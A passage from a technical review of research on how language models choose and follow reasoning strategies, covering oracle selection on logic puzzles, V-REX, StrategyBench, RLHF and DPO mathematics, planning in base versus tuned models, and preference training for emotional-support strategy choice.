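A model can also get the right answer by luck, without any reasoning. *INFUSER* (2026), which describes a method for training reasoning models, leaves pure multiple-choice tests out of its comparison of repeated attempts because a model can cover a small set of possible answers by guessing. A TruthQuest puzzle with three people has eight possible answers, so four independent blind guesses would include the right one 41% of the time. With six people there are 64 possible answers, and the chance drops to 6%. But the oracle's lead over Phi-4's best single prompt was larger with six people (37.5 points) than with three (25.1 points), so guessing explains only a small part of that lead.

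The ZebraLogic results fit the same explanation. Oracle selection raised Phi-4's score on ZebraLogic from 27.3% to 37.7%, and Qwen3's from 32.0% to 36.4%. Qwen3 solved more than 90% of the smaller puzzles with every prompt and no more than 9% of the larger ones. When nearly every puzzle is either easy or too hard for a model, more attempts add little, whether or not they use different strategies.

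The missing control is to attempt each puzzle four times with the same strategy and count the puzzles solved at least once. If one attempt with each of the four strategies solves clearly more, the strategies complement each other. A stricter test would use some attempts to find the best strategy for each puzzle and then check that choice on new attempts, so that luck in the first set would not inflate the result.

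Zhang and colleagues collected part of the data for this control by sampling the prompt with no named strategy four times per question, but they do not report in their text or tables the share of puzzles that at least one of those attempts solved. Oota and colleagues ran the control on household tasks and found that repeated attempts with one method beat the oracle. However, the model already solved more than 90% of those tasks, so the result does not show whether the same is true for logic puzzles.

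Two other papers are consistent with this. *Reasoning Quality Matters* (2026), a study of text search, ran the same model 64 times and kept the best of several rankings for each query. This improved the results on all four collections tested, without changing the strategy. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared asking for one solution to each of 80 mathematics problems with asking for several strategies, and counted a problem as solved if any of the strategies gave the right answer. For the GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models, the difference was not distinguishable from chance. The Claude model did worse when asked for several strategies. It solved eight problems only when asked for one solution, and one problem only when asked for several strategies.

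There is better evidence that different *kinds* of task call for different strategies. *StyleBench* (2025) compared several styles of prompting and found that none was best everywhere. Methods that search through many lines of thought did well on open-ended problems but needed large models, while terse styles used much less text on well-defined tasks. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also designed arithmetic problems on which a model does better if it matches its strategy to the problem. It is still unknown whether the best strategy also varies from one truth-teller puzzle to the next.

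### Choosing among finished answers

Zhang and colleagues also tried to close some of the gap with the oracle. They had the model solve each puzzle once with each strategy and then picked one of the four answers. One rule took the majority answer, another took the answer to which the model had assigned the highest probability, and another took the answer it had produced with the least uncertainty. They also tried R1-Distill as a verifier. It read each solution in pieces of about 100 words and judged after each piece whether the reasoning was correct so far. They then chose the solution in which the verifier had the highest average confidence.

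On TruthQuest, Phi-4 scored 49.0% with its best single prompt and 54.9% with a majority vote, while R1-Distill rose from 63.4% to 68.4%. The best rules reached 57.3% for Phi-4 (a vote with ties broken by probability) and 74.1% for R1-Distill (the verifier). On ZebraLogic, the best rules added only 1.0 point for Phi-4 and 2.4 for Qwen3. The best-rule figures are slightly inflated because the best of six rules was picked after the scores were known.

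The verifier did not help consistently. It added about 10 points when R1-Distill judged its own solutions on TruthQuest. When R1-Distill judged Phi-4's solutions to the same puzzles, the score was 46.9%, lower than with Phi-4's best single prompt.

These methods improve accuracy without having the model choose a strategy beforehand. The model solves every puzzle with all four strategies, and the methods then select among the attempts based on their answers. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier work improved accuracy by voting over repeated attempts with a single prompt, so the gains do not show that using different strategies helped. The comparison with four attempts under one strategy is missing here too.

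### Choosing the next question about an image

*V-REX* (Fan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) separated choosing a strategy from carrying it out more cleanly, using questions about images. Five annotators broke each problem into a chain of two to six smaller questions, ending with the problem itself. The 702 chains cover flowcharts, maps, traffic scenes, puzzles and other material.

In the planning task, the model sees the image and the final question, and at each step picks the most useful next question from four options. For example, asking about the condition of the two vehicles helps to find out who caused a traffic accident, but asking how many vehicles are in the picture does not. After each choice, the model receives the correct answer to the question it picked, so mistakes in reading the image don't lower its planning score. In the task that measures following, the model receives the annotators'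 questions in order and answers each one. Both scores are the percentage of intermediate steps that the model gets right.

The options here are concrete questions rather than general approaches, so this is closer to writing a good hint than to selecting a strategy as CoPlanner tests it. In some of CoPlanner's results, writing a good hint seemed to matter more than the choice of strategy.

Fan and colleagues tested 32 models. The table shows the average scores of a few of them.

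| Model | Planning | Following |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B Instruct | 33.0 | 59.9 |
| InternVL3 8B | 51.2 | 66.1 |
| InternVL3 9B | 73.1 | 68.6 |
| InternVL3 38B | 81.6 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 72.7 | 76.4 |
| GPT-5 | 84.4 | 84.6 |
| o3 | 86.1 | 84.2 |

In V-REX, all 12 models with fewer than 7 billion parameters scored higher on following than on planning. Eight of the 12 largest models, a group that includes the six proprietary ones, scored higher on planning. The pattern Wang and colleagues described, good following but poor planning, therefore holds for the small models but not for most of the large ones.

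Across the 32 models, planning and following scores have a correlation of about 0.87, and much of that probably comes from size, since larger models are better at both. Among models of similar size, planning varies much more than following. In the group with 7 to 10 billion parameters, planning scores ranged from 48.0% to 73.1%, while following scores ranged only from 65.3% to 71.1%. InternVL3 8B and 9B, which belong to the same family, differ by 22 points in planning but by less than 3 in following. Something other than size must therefore affect planning far more than following.

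Training a model to reason at length before answering did not consistently help. With 2 billion parameters, the "Thinking" version of Qwen3-VL scored 16 points higher on planning than the "Instruct" version. With 4 billion it scored 3 points higher, and with 8 billion it scored almost 4 points lower.

The largest models' near-equal scores on the two tasks do not show equal ability, because each task's difficulty depends on its wrong options. When Fan and colleagues increased the number of options in the planning task from four to eight, GPT-5's score fell from 84.4% to 55.8% and o3's from 86.1% to 59.5%. Guessing explains only part of these drops, since its expected score falls from 25% to 12.5%. They did not make a similar change to the strategy-following task, so it is unclear which of the two abilities is stronger in these models.

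The planning score also counts the annotators' chain as the only good route. In one example, a model working alone counted the cars in a picture correctly by checking them one at a time. In the planning task, the same model preferred questions that did not match the chain, and it ended with the wrong count. So some planning errors are probably reasonable choices that the annotators did not make.

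Poor planning often did little damage to the final answer. GPT-5 still answered the final question correctly 84.3% of the time when it had picked at least one unhelpful question, compared with 53.6% when it had given at least one wrong answer in the task that tested following. All 12 of the largest models showed the same pattern. An unhelpful question wastes a step, while a wrong answer gives the model false information to build on. GPT-5 also answered 77.1% of the final questions correctly with no intermediate steps, so it often did not need the plan. Experiments that mark only final answers, as CoPlanner does, can therefore easily miss differences in planning.

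### Writing a strategy that another model can use

Knowing a good strategy might also mean being able to state one. *StrategyBench* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability with tasks from BIG-Bench, the collection from which BBH was drawn. One model, the generator, receives three solved examples of a task and writes a general strategy for it. A second, the executor, receives that strategy and a new question of the same type. The main experiment used Qwen3 8B as the generator and Qwen3 4B as the executor.

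The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the six task categories and for BBH. "Examples" means the model answers from the solved examples without a written strategy, and "steps" means the prompt also asks for step-by-step reasoning.

| Method | Numerical | Logic | Language | Procedural | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 34.3 | 11.2 | 4.4 | 0.8 | 11.6 |
| Strategy | 15.9 | 38.6 | 22.1 | 1.0 | 15.3 |
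| Examples and steps | 57.3 | 43.1 | 19.4 | 19.9 | 21.4 |
| Strategy and steps | 69.6 | 55.3 | 36.1 | 26.0 | 37.8 |

Providing the strategy alone more than tripled the executor's score on logic tasks but more than halved it on numerical ones. Tan and colleagues had told the executor to output only the final answer, and a rule for a long calculation helps little when the model cannot write out the steps. When the prompt asked for steps, adding a strategy raised the score in every category, by 4 to 17 points.

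However, the baselines are suspiciously low. Many BBH tasks are multiple choice, so a score of 11.6% is probably worse than guessing. Scores in some categories are below 1%, which suggests that the model often failed to give its answer in the required form. The strategy may therefore help partly by making the answer format clear. Giving the executor a strategy written for a different task with the same answer format would help test this.

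The size of the generator made little difference. With Qwen3 4B as the executor, strategies from generators with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters produced scores of 18.5% to 20.9%. The executor mattered more, but a larger one was not always better, since Qwen3 8B did worse than Qwen3 4B with strategies from every generator. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their scores do not show whether a wrong answer comes from a bad strategy or from an executor that failed to apply a good one.

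They also fine-tuned the generator on strategies written by Google's Gemini 3 Flash, keeping only those that had improved the answers to new questions. This taught the generator to use the required format but did not make its strategies more useful. On tasks like those in training, the share of its strategies in that format rose from 7% to 62%, and the executor's answers became more consistent from one attempt to the next, but the percentage of correct answers fell slightly.

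## What instruction and preference tuning change in a model

Like the fine-tuning that Tan and colleagues tried, preference fine-tuning could improve the form of a model's output more than its strategies. This depends on what it optimises and what people prefer.

### What preference fine-tuning optimises

Suppose that a labeller reads a prompt *x* and prefers response *a* to response *b*. The reward model in RLHF gives the two responses the numbers *r*(*x*, *a*) and *r*(*x*, *b*). The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, turns the difference between the two numbers into the probability that a labeller prefers *a*:

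P(*a* preferred to *b*) = σ(*r*(*x*, *a*) − *r*(*x*, *b*)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all comparisons:

Reward-model loss = −log σ(*r*(*x*, *a*) − *r*(*x*, *b*))

The loss is 0.13 if the preferred response leads by 2, and 2.13 if it trails by 2.

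In the next step, the language model writes responses *y* to many prompts, and training adjusts it to make the average of this quantity as large as possible:

RLHF objective = *r*(*x*, *y*) − β log(π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*))

Here π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model in training writes *y* in reply to *x*, and π₀(*y* | *x*) is the same probability for a frozen copy made before this stage. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from the copy. The positive number β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards odd texts that the reward model scores too highly.

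Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO in 2023, started from the exact solution to this problem. The best possible π is proportional to π₀(*y* | *x*) multiplied by e to the power *r*(*x*, *y*)/β. Solving for the reward gives β log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when we subtract one response's reward from the other's, so the Bradley-Terry loss becomes

DPO loss = −log σ(β log(π(*a* | *x*)/π₀(*a* | *x*)) − β log(π(*b* | *x*)/π₀(*b* | *x*)))

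This uses only the recorded pairs, so the language model does not have to write new responses during training.

To see what this means for strategy, take the puzzle about three truth-tellers and liars again. Suppose that a model can give only two responses. One is a short argument that starts from C's claim, and the other is a table of all eight combinations. Both reach the right answer. Before tuning, the model writes the short argument 20% of the time. If a share *q* of labellers prefers the short argument, the solution above multiplies the odds of writing it by (*q*/(1 − *q*)) to the power 1/β. With β = 1, the results are as follows:

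| Labellers who prefer the short argument | How often the tuned model writes it |
|---|---|
| 25% | 8% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 75% | 43% |

The formula includes the labellers' preference but not the merits of the strategy. If labellers find a neat table more convincing, tuning makes the short argument rarer. If the table often led to mistakes and the labellers noticed them, *q* would rise and tuning would favour the short argument. Since *q* can differ from prompt to prompt, the objective can also teach a model to match strategies to problems, but only to the extent that labellers prefer the strategy that suits each problem.

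In practice, a lower β, which loosens the penalty, can improve mathematics with little effect on instruction following. *GroupDPO* (2026) reports tests of a DPO variant that compares responses in groups of eight, starting from a supervised version of the open model Olmo 3 7B. As β rose from 2 to 15, the best average score on mathematics fell from 52.6 to 39.1, while the score on IFEval, a test of checkable instructions such as length limits, stayed between 84 and 86.

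### What labellers preferred in InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues started from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in sizes from 1.3 to 175 billion parameters. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for roughly 13,000 prompts and ranked responses to roughly 33,000 more. The rankings trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters. Each ranking covered four to nine responses, which gave up to 36 pairs for the Bradley-Terry loss.

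Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. They preferred even the smallest InstructGPT to a GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. The tuned models were more likely than GPT-3 to attempt the task the user asked for and to keep to explicit constraints, such as a limit of two paragraphs. When summarising a text or answering questions about it, they made up facts about half as often.

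These gains are mostly in instruction following. Ouyang and colleagues did not measure whether the models chose better methods for solving problems. Tuning at first lowered scores on some public tests, including a reading comprehension test that requires arithmetic, but mixing pretraining text back into the training undid most of that loss. InstructGPT fits the first half of the CoPlanner claim, that tuned models are good at following instructions, but leaves the second half open.

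### A base model and its tuned version

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. The CoPlanner experiment lacks this comparison. They looked for planning inside the network while it wrote short Python programs.

They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable word or idea. A feature counts as planning if it meets two criteria:

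- **Future-token encoding:** the feature promotes a token that the model has not written yet but will write later. Nainani and colleagues check this by converting the feature into a ranking of the whole vocabulary and looking for the later token near the top.
- **Precursor influence:** the feature affects the route to that token. The researchers suppress the feature at the early position and let the model continue. The next token must change, at least one token on the way must change, and the later token must disappear.

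In one task, the program has to sort pairs of school subjects and marks by the mark. The tuned model writes a sorting command that ends with "key=lambda x: x[1]", where the 1 refers to the second item in each pair because Python counts from zero. Just before the model writes the comma that introduces this part, a feature at the word "sorted" already ranks "1" above every other token, which meets the first criterion. When the researchers suppress the feature, the program fails its test because the model writes a closing bracket instead of the comma and ends the function without the "1". This change meets the second criterion and shows that the model wrote the comma because of the "1" that would come eight tokens later.

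The second criterion is necessary because a model can contain information that it doesn't use. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) had models complete rhyming couplets. In the largest Qwen, Llama and Gemma models they tested, they could predict the coming rhyme from the internal state at the end of the first line. But when they replaced that state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B regularly switched to the new rhyme.

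Nainani and colleagues tested their method on 60 programming tasks that the tuned version of Gemma-2-2B could solve. For 24 of them, they could clearly determine whether the model had planned or improvised. It planned on 13 and improvised on 11. The base version solved all 11 of the improvised tasks but only seven of the 13 planned ones. Base models in such comparisons often have trouble understanding the request, but this one's success on the improvised tasks suggests that it had no general trouble doing so.

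If the base version's six failures were spread at random over the 24 tasks, all six would fall on planned tasks only about 1.3% of the time. But the planned tasks may be harder. The tuned version's perfect record also results from how the researchers picked the tasks, so the scores alone are weak evidence of what tuning changed.

The better evidence is that the same method often found planning inside the base version too. One programming task requires computing tetrahedral numbers, which count the balls in a triangular pyramid. Both versions planned towards the "2" in the correct formula, *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/6. The base version also planned towards a minus sign, which belongs to a wrong formula, and wrote that formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus sign, it wrote the correct one. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning refines planning but does not create it.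 That is a lot to infer from one small model and a few detailed cases, although even one clear case shows that a base model can plan.

### Planning a word and choosing a strategy

A strategy can govern hundreds of tokens, and often no single word stands for it, so a plan for a "1" eight tokens ahead is not a strategy. Choosing a strategy well also means favouring an approach that suits the problem over others that don't. The two criteria can show that a model has planned a later word, but not why it chose that word or whether the choice was good.

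In one task, when Nainani and colleagues suppressed the "2" in the tuned version, it abandoned the formula and instead tried to compute each tetrahedral number from the previous one. In another, which required a program to arrange digits into the largest possible number, the tuned version planned to sort them, while the base version turned to Python's "max" function and never sorted. Tuning seems to have improved the choice of method here, but the experiment does not show whether the tuned version compared methods or had just seen more programs of this kind.

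Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found no general advantage for tuned models. They gave Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where choosing "an" rather than "a" requires anticipating the word "accountant". The base versions did slightly better. In a second task, the model had to work out how many dogs were left before choosing "is" or "are", and the tuned versions did much better. The base versions gave the right number even after the wrong verb, so they could do the subtraction. Hanna and Ameisen attribute the difference to the training data, since the first task resembles ordinary text and the second involves the sort of mathematics that instruction tuning emphasises.

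### The same model after each stage of training

Gemma's developers released only the base and final models, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning from those of preference training. The Allen Institute for AI releases its models after every training stage. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a "Think" version, which reasons at length before it answers, and an "Instruct" version, which answers more directly. Both went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. A third version, "RL-Zero", went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

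In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how much these models' answers vary in meaning. They drew 16 answers to each prompt in 15 sets of tasks. The table shows the change in diversity at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
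| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93 |

DPO reduced diversity much more in Instruct than in Think, which had little diversity left by then. The effect of preference training therefore depends on the data and the earlier training stages, and a result for one model may not hold for another.

Low diversity across attempts at a problem can mean that a model answers every problem in the same way and cannot adapt, or that it always picks the best strategy for each problem. Karouzos and colleagues removed the reasoning before they compared the answers, so their figures do not distinguish between these cases.

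The results on school mathematics suggest that much of the training makes a model more reliable at what it can already do. The base model solved 56% of the problems in one attempt, and the final Think model solved 93%. Every version solved between 94% and 97% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts.

Other comparisons found little change at the DPO stage. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), the older OLMo 2 7B failed to recall information from its prompt in 194 of 400 trials before supervised fine-tuning (SFT), 58 after it, 49 after DPO and 48 after reinforcement learning. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), a study of risky choices, found no systematic change in Olmo 3 from either DPO or reinforcement learning. Olmo 3's developers, however, report gains for Think at every stage and write that their preference data extends its reasoning "beyond what SFT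 alone can provide".

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) examines how Olmo 3 Instruct adds numbers with up to six digits after each of its three post-training stages. Dalton had the model from each stage write out its working, then gave that working to the other two and asked them for the answer. All three did about equally well when given the same working, and all three did better with working from the final model than with working from either earlier one. Reinforcement learning, the final stage, had apparently improved how the model wrote its reasoning rather than how well it used it. DPO made the model's later steps depend more on what it had written about carrying digits, without a comparable gain in accuracy. Because addition has a standard method, these results are more about carrying out a strategy than choosing one.

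Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested timing directly, in three steps:

1. They sorted the sentences in a reasoning model's output into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal.
2. For each kind, they found an adjustment to the base model's internal state that makes it produce a step of that kind.
3. They let the base model solve problems. Wherever the reasoning model would have continued differently, they used its internal state to pick one of the adjustments.

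For four models trained by reinforcement learning alone, steering the base models closed about 76% of the gap in accuracy on mathematics problems, although it affected only 5% to 12% of the tokens. When the kind of step was picked at random, steering closed only 20% to 28% of the gap in the two models tested that way. For four models trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, steering closed less than 10% of the gap on average.

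This is good evidence that reinforcement learning teaches a model when to take a step it could already carry out, though researchers dispute whether such training also adds new abilities. These steps are smaller than strategies, since checking a result can be part of almost any approach. The comparison did not include a model whose only further training was on preferences, so it cannot show whether preference training teaches the same thing.

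### Training for reasoning can weaken instruction following

If following instructions and choosing a strategy are separate abilities, training might also improve a model's reasoning while making it worse at following instructions. Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, tested this with 420 mathematics problems. Each had one to three requirements that a program can check, such as using no commas or answering entirely in lower case. The best of 23 reasoning models, Qwen3-14B, met all the requirements on only 51% of the problems.

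Fu and colleagues then trained four base models on mathematics in several ways. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy across a range of mathematics tests.

| Training | All requirements met (%) | Accuracy in mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 16.0 | 13.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 7.9 | 23.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 7.6 | 32.8 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 10.5 | 28.4 |

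Supervised fine-tuning cut the number of problems on which this model met every requirement from 67 to 33, far more than sampling error would explain. For the other three base models, each kind of training lowered the number by between two and nine problems out of 420, and each of these drops is small enough to be due to chance. There was also little room for the number to fall, since none of the base models met all the requirements on more than 16% of the problems.

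Long reasoning seems to be part of the cause. When Fu and colleagues repeated the requirements at the end of Qwen3-32B's reasoning, the share of problems on which it met all of them rose from 44% to 59%, but the share it solved fell from 70% to 64%. The model could therefore meet many of the requirements it had missed, and may have lost track of them while reasoning.

Requirements about commas and capital letters are very different from a request to use a particular strategy. *ReasonIF* (2025) comes somewhat closer by testing instructions about the reasoning itself, such as its language or length. None of the open models it covers, including DeepSeek-R1 and versions of Qwen3, complied in more than a quarter of cases. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, when the models were told to use a named strategy, R1-Distill also did so less often than Phi-4, and this held for every strategy.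 But those two models differ in size and origin as well as in training, so the gap may have other causes.

The trade-off appears to be avoidable. Among the 23 models that Fu and colleagues tested, those that solved more problems also tended to meet more of the requirements. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, whose training data included instruction following alongside mathematics and code, is a clearer counterexample. It scored 93.8% on IFEval and 96.2% on the mathematics test MATH, compared with 85.8% and 49.2% for OLMo 2 Instruct 32B, its developers' previous instruction-tuned model of the same size.

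## Preference training aimed at the choice of strategy

Ordinary preference pairs rarely compare one strategy with another, but two groups of researchers have built pairs that do. One group trained models to choose how to respond to a person in distress, and the other trained a model to decide whether to solve a problem by writing a computer program or by reasoning in words. DPO gave better results than supervised fine-tuning alone in both cases. But the judgements came from another language model in the first case and from a scoring rule in the second, so neither experiment shows what models would learn from people's own preferences.

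### Choosing how to support someone

ESConv is a collection of about 1,300 conversations in which one crowdworker describes a personal problem and another tries to help. Each of the helper's turns is labeled with one of eight strategies. Helpers usually find out what is wrong first, then offer comfort, and then turn to solutions.

In *Can Large Language Models be Good Emotional Supporter?*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2024) stopped these conversations at 4,833 points and had three models pick the next strategy. The table shows the percentage of times each strategy came up.

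| Strategy | Human helpers | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | LLaMA 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 16.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 19.6 |
| Restatement | 7.4 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 8.0 |
| Reflection of feelings | 12.0 | 10.2 | 14.4 | 11.0 |
| Self-disclosure | 12.9 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 7.3 |
| Affirmation and reassurance | 17.9 | 60.0 | 64.0 | 32.0 |
| Suggestions | 16.1 | 20.7 | 7.6 | 11.2 |
| Information | 11.9 | 2.8 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
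| Other | 5.2 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 4.7 |

GPT-4 and ChatGPT chose reassurance more than three times as often as the human helpers and hardly ever asked a question. LLaMA 2 70B came closest to the human helpers' mix of strategies. It was also the only one of the three without instruction or preference tuning, since Kang and colleagues list the base version. Tuning may have made the other two models more likely to reassure people, which labellers may well like. But the three models differ in many other ways, and only the LLaMA prompt included worked examples.

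All three models were clearly more accurate than this experiment's random-choice baseline. Kang and colleagues describe the accuracy as similar to random selection, but with 4,833 cases the standard error is only about 0.6 points. The shuffling test that Oota and colleagues used is more informative here, and its expected result follows from the percentages above. The next table shows how often each way of choosing matches the label.

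| Choice | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | LLaMA 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own picks | 22.1 | 20.5 | 17.5 |
| The same picks, shuffled (calculated) | 16.4 | 15.9 | 14.6 |
| Always reassurance (calculated) | 17.9 | 17.9 | 17.9 |
| Random choice | 12.6 | 12.6 | 12.6 |

The models' picks scored 3 to 6 points higher than the shuffled ones, so they depended somewhat on the conversation. But LLaMA would have scored slightly higher by choosing reassurance every time.

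Kang and colleagues also report macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of all strategies, so rare strategies count as much as common ones. A strategy's F1 combines how often the model is right when it picks that strategy with how often it picks it when that is the labelled strategy. With eight strategies, a model that ignores the conversation can expect a macro F1 of at most 12.5 out of 100. A higher score is evidence that the model's choices fit the conversation.

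Chain-of-thought prompting made the models worse at choosing a strategy. When Kang and colleagues had ChatGPT describe the person's state before choosing, its macro F1 fell from 13.5 to 9.6, and LLaMA 2 70B's fell from 14.6 to 12.7. Supervised fine-tuning worked better, and a separate planner, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model that they trained on the strategy labels, scored 21.1.

Bias was measured with the Bradley-Terry model. When a language model picks a different strategy from the one in the label, the picked strategy "beats" the labelled one. Each strategy gets a strength based on its wins and losses, scaled so that the average is 1. The bias is the standard deviation of these strengths. It is 0 when they are all equal and, with eight strategies, reaches its maximum of √7 (about 2.65) when one strategy has all the strength. ChatGPT had a bias of 1.38, LLaMA 2 70B 0.47 and the trained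 planner 0.36.

### Preference pairs from simulated conversations

Supervised fine-tuning on such labels shows a model which strategy to use, but not which alternatives would have been worse. Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter*, set out to supply the missing comparisons. They started from 100 conversations in ExTES, a collection that ChatGPT generated, and merged its strategies into eight. They then used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a branching set of possibilities and spends most of its effort on the promising branches. GPT-4o-mini played every role:

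1. **Rating:** it rates how well each of the eight strategies would suit the supporter's next turn.
2. **Selection:** the search follows the branch with the highest value of *Q* + *P*√*N*/(*n* + 1). Here *Q* is the branch's average reward so far, *P* is its share of the ratings, *n* is the number of visits to it, and *N* is the number of visits to the turn before. The second term favours branches that the search has rarely tried.
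3. **Simulation:** GPT-4o-mini writes a reply that uses the strategy, answers as the person seeking help, and continues the conversation for a few turns with the top-rated strategies.
4. **Grading:** it grades the supporter's replies from 0 to 4 on empathy (*E*), information (*I*), similarity to a human (*H*) and strategy (*S*). The reward is (*E* + *I* + *H* + 7*S*)/10 − 3, and the search uses it to update the averages along the branch.
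5. **Pairing:** the researchers keep complete conversations in which every turn has an average reward above 0.5. They pair each of these turns with alternatives at the same point that scored below 0.5.

Strategy makes up 70% of the grade. A reply that scores 3 on everything gets a reward of 0, and a reply needs a weighted average above 3.5 to pass the threshold. Some rejected replies may therefore be quite good.

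This produced 423 conversations, with 3,113 preferred turns and 8,157 rejected ones. Zhao and colleagues then ran DPO on these pairs, one turn at a time. *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (2026) finds that many such systems provide little guidance on how the strategy should change as a conversation develops. Training on single turns addresses this weakness.

When people compared the replies in 100 pairs, they judged the preferred reply better on strategy 61% of the time and the rejected one better 15% of the time. For empathy, the figures were 46% for the preferred reply and 33% for the rejected one. The pairs therefore concern strategy more than ordinary preference data does, but they do not isolate it from other qualities such as empathy.

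In one example from Zhao and colleagues, a woman who is separating from her husband asks for advice on how to start healing. The preferred reply is labeled "affirmation" and runs to 73 words, with several suggestions and some encouragement. The four rejected replies are each 20 to 26 words long. Two of them have different strategy labels but identical text, which asks her to name one small step she could take this week. A model could learn from these pairs to write longer replies. It is also debatable whether affirmation suits a request for advice better than the rejected reply that shares information about journaling and new hobbies.

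### Accuracy and bias after training

Zhao and colleagues trained three instruction-tuned models both with full training, which adjusts all of a model's parameters, and with LoRA, which adjusts only a small added set. For comparison, they also ran supervised fine-tuning on a subset of the same data. In the table, "CSO" stands for Chain-of-Strategy Optimization.

| Model and training | Macro F1 before | Supervised | CSO | Bias before | Supervised | CSO |
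|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, full | 29.8 | 30.3 | 33.1 | 1.18 | 2.65 | 1.11 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, LoRA | 29.8 | 31.3 | 34.5 | 1.18 | 2.65 | 1.11 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, full | 19.8 | 21.7 | 28.8 | 2.47 | 2.34 | 1.92 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, LoRA | 19.8 | 21.5 | 23.2 | 2.47 | 2.45 | 2.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B, full | 31.3 | 32.5 | 35.6 | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.54 |
| Gemma 2 9B, LoRA | 31.3 | 31.4 | 35.8 | 1.33 | 1.55 | 1.23 |

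CSO scored 1.6 to 7.1 points higher than supervised fine-tuning on macro F1 in all six rows of the table, which has no error bars. Zhao and colleagues did not include a random-choice baseline, but a model that ignores the conversation can score at most 12.5, and all three models scored well above that even before this training.

An ablation, which changes one part of a system to see what it contributes, suggests that the content of the preferences matters. Zhao and colleagues kept the preferred replies but drew the rejected strategies at random rather than from the low-scoring branches. With LoRA, macro F1 dropped from 34.5 to 31.8 for LLaMA and from 35.8 to 29.9 for Gemma, but only from 23.2 to 22.9 for Qwen. For two of the three models, most or all of the advantage over supervised fine-tuning came from comparisons with strategies that scored poorly in the search.

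The result is not specific to DPO. Zhao and colleagues tried five preference-training methods on each model, with both full training and LoRA. Macro F1 was higher than after supervised fine-tuning in 27 of the 30 runs.

The bias figures are harder to interpret. After supervised fine-tuning, LLaMA's bias was 2.65, the highest possible value. A model that always picked the same strategy would have this bias, but it could not score above 12.5 on macro F1, and LLaMA scored over 30. The bias can also reach its maximum if the model always picks one particular strategy when it is the labelled strategy, because that strategy then never loses to another and its strength grows without limit. The jump from 1.18 to 2.65 may therefore be due to a single strategy.

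### Rewarding a match with the label

In *Mitigating Strategy Preference Bias in Emotional Support Conversation via Uncertainty Estimations*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) followed supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning that used no preference pairs. The reward combined accuracy and confidence. They sampled ten replies to each conversation, and the accuracy part was the share of replies whose strategy matched the label.

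The second part of the reward depended on how varied the strategies in the ten replies were. If at least one matched the label, the reward was higher when the model chose consistently, and if none did, it was higher when the model tried many different strategies. For example, suppose the model has eight strategies to choose from, and seven of its ten replies use the right one while the other three all use the same wrong one. The reward is then 0.70 for accuracy plus 0.71 for consistency.

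The table shows macro F1 for two models, first on ESConv with its eight strategies and then on ExTES with 16.

| Training | Qwen, ESConv | LLaMA, ESConv | Qwen, ExTES | LLaMA, ExTES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompting) | 8.1 | 7.6 | 13.6 | 6.8 |
| Supervised | 22.1 | 21.8 | 40.5 | 41.3 |
| Reward for correctness and format | 26.3 | 22.7 | 46.0 | 45.8 |
| Reward for accuracy and confidence | 26.2 | 24.3 | 47.5 | 48.8 |

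Most of the improvement here came from supervised fine-tuning, which added between 14 and 35 points. It added less than two in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, which started from only 100 conversations. With enough labelled examples, supervised training can evidently teach a model to predict the labelled strategy, although some of the gain may come from learning to use the labels' names correctly.

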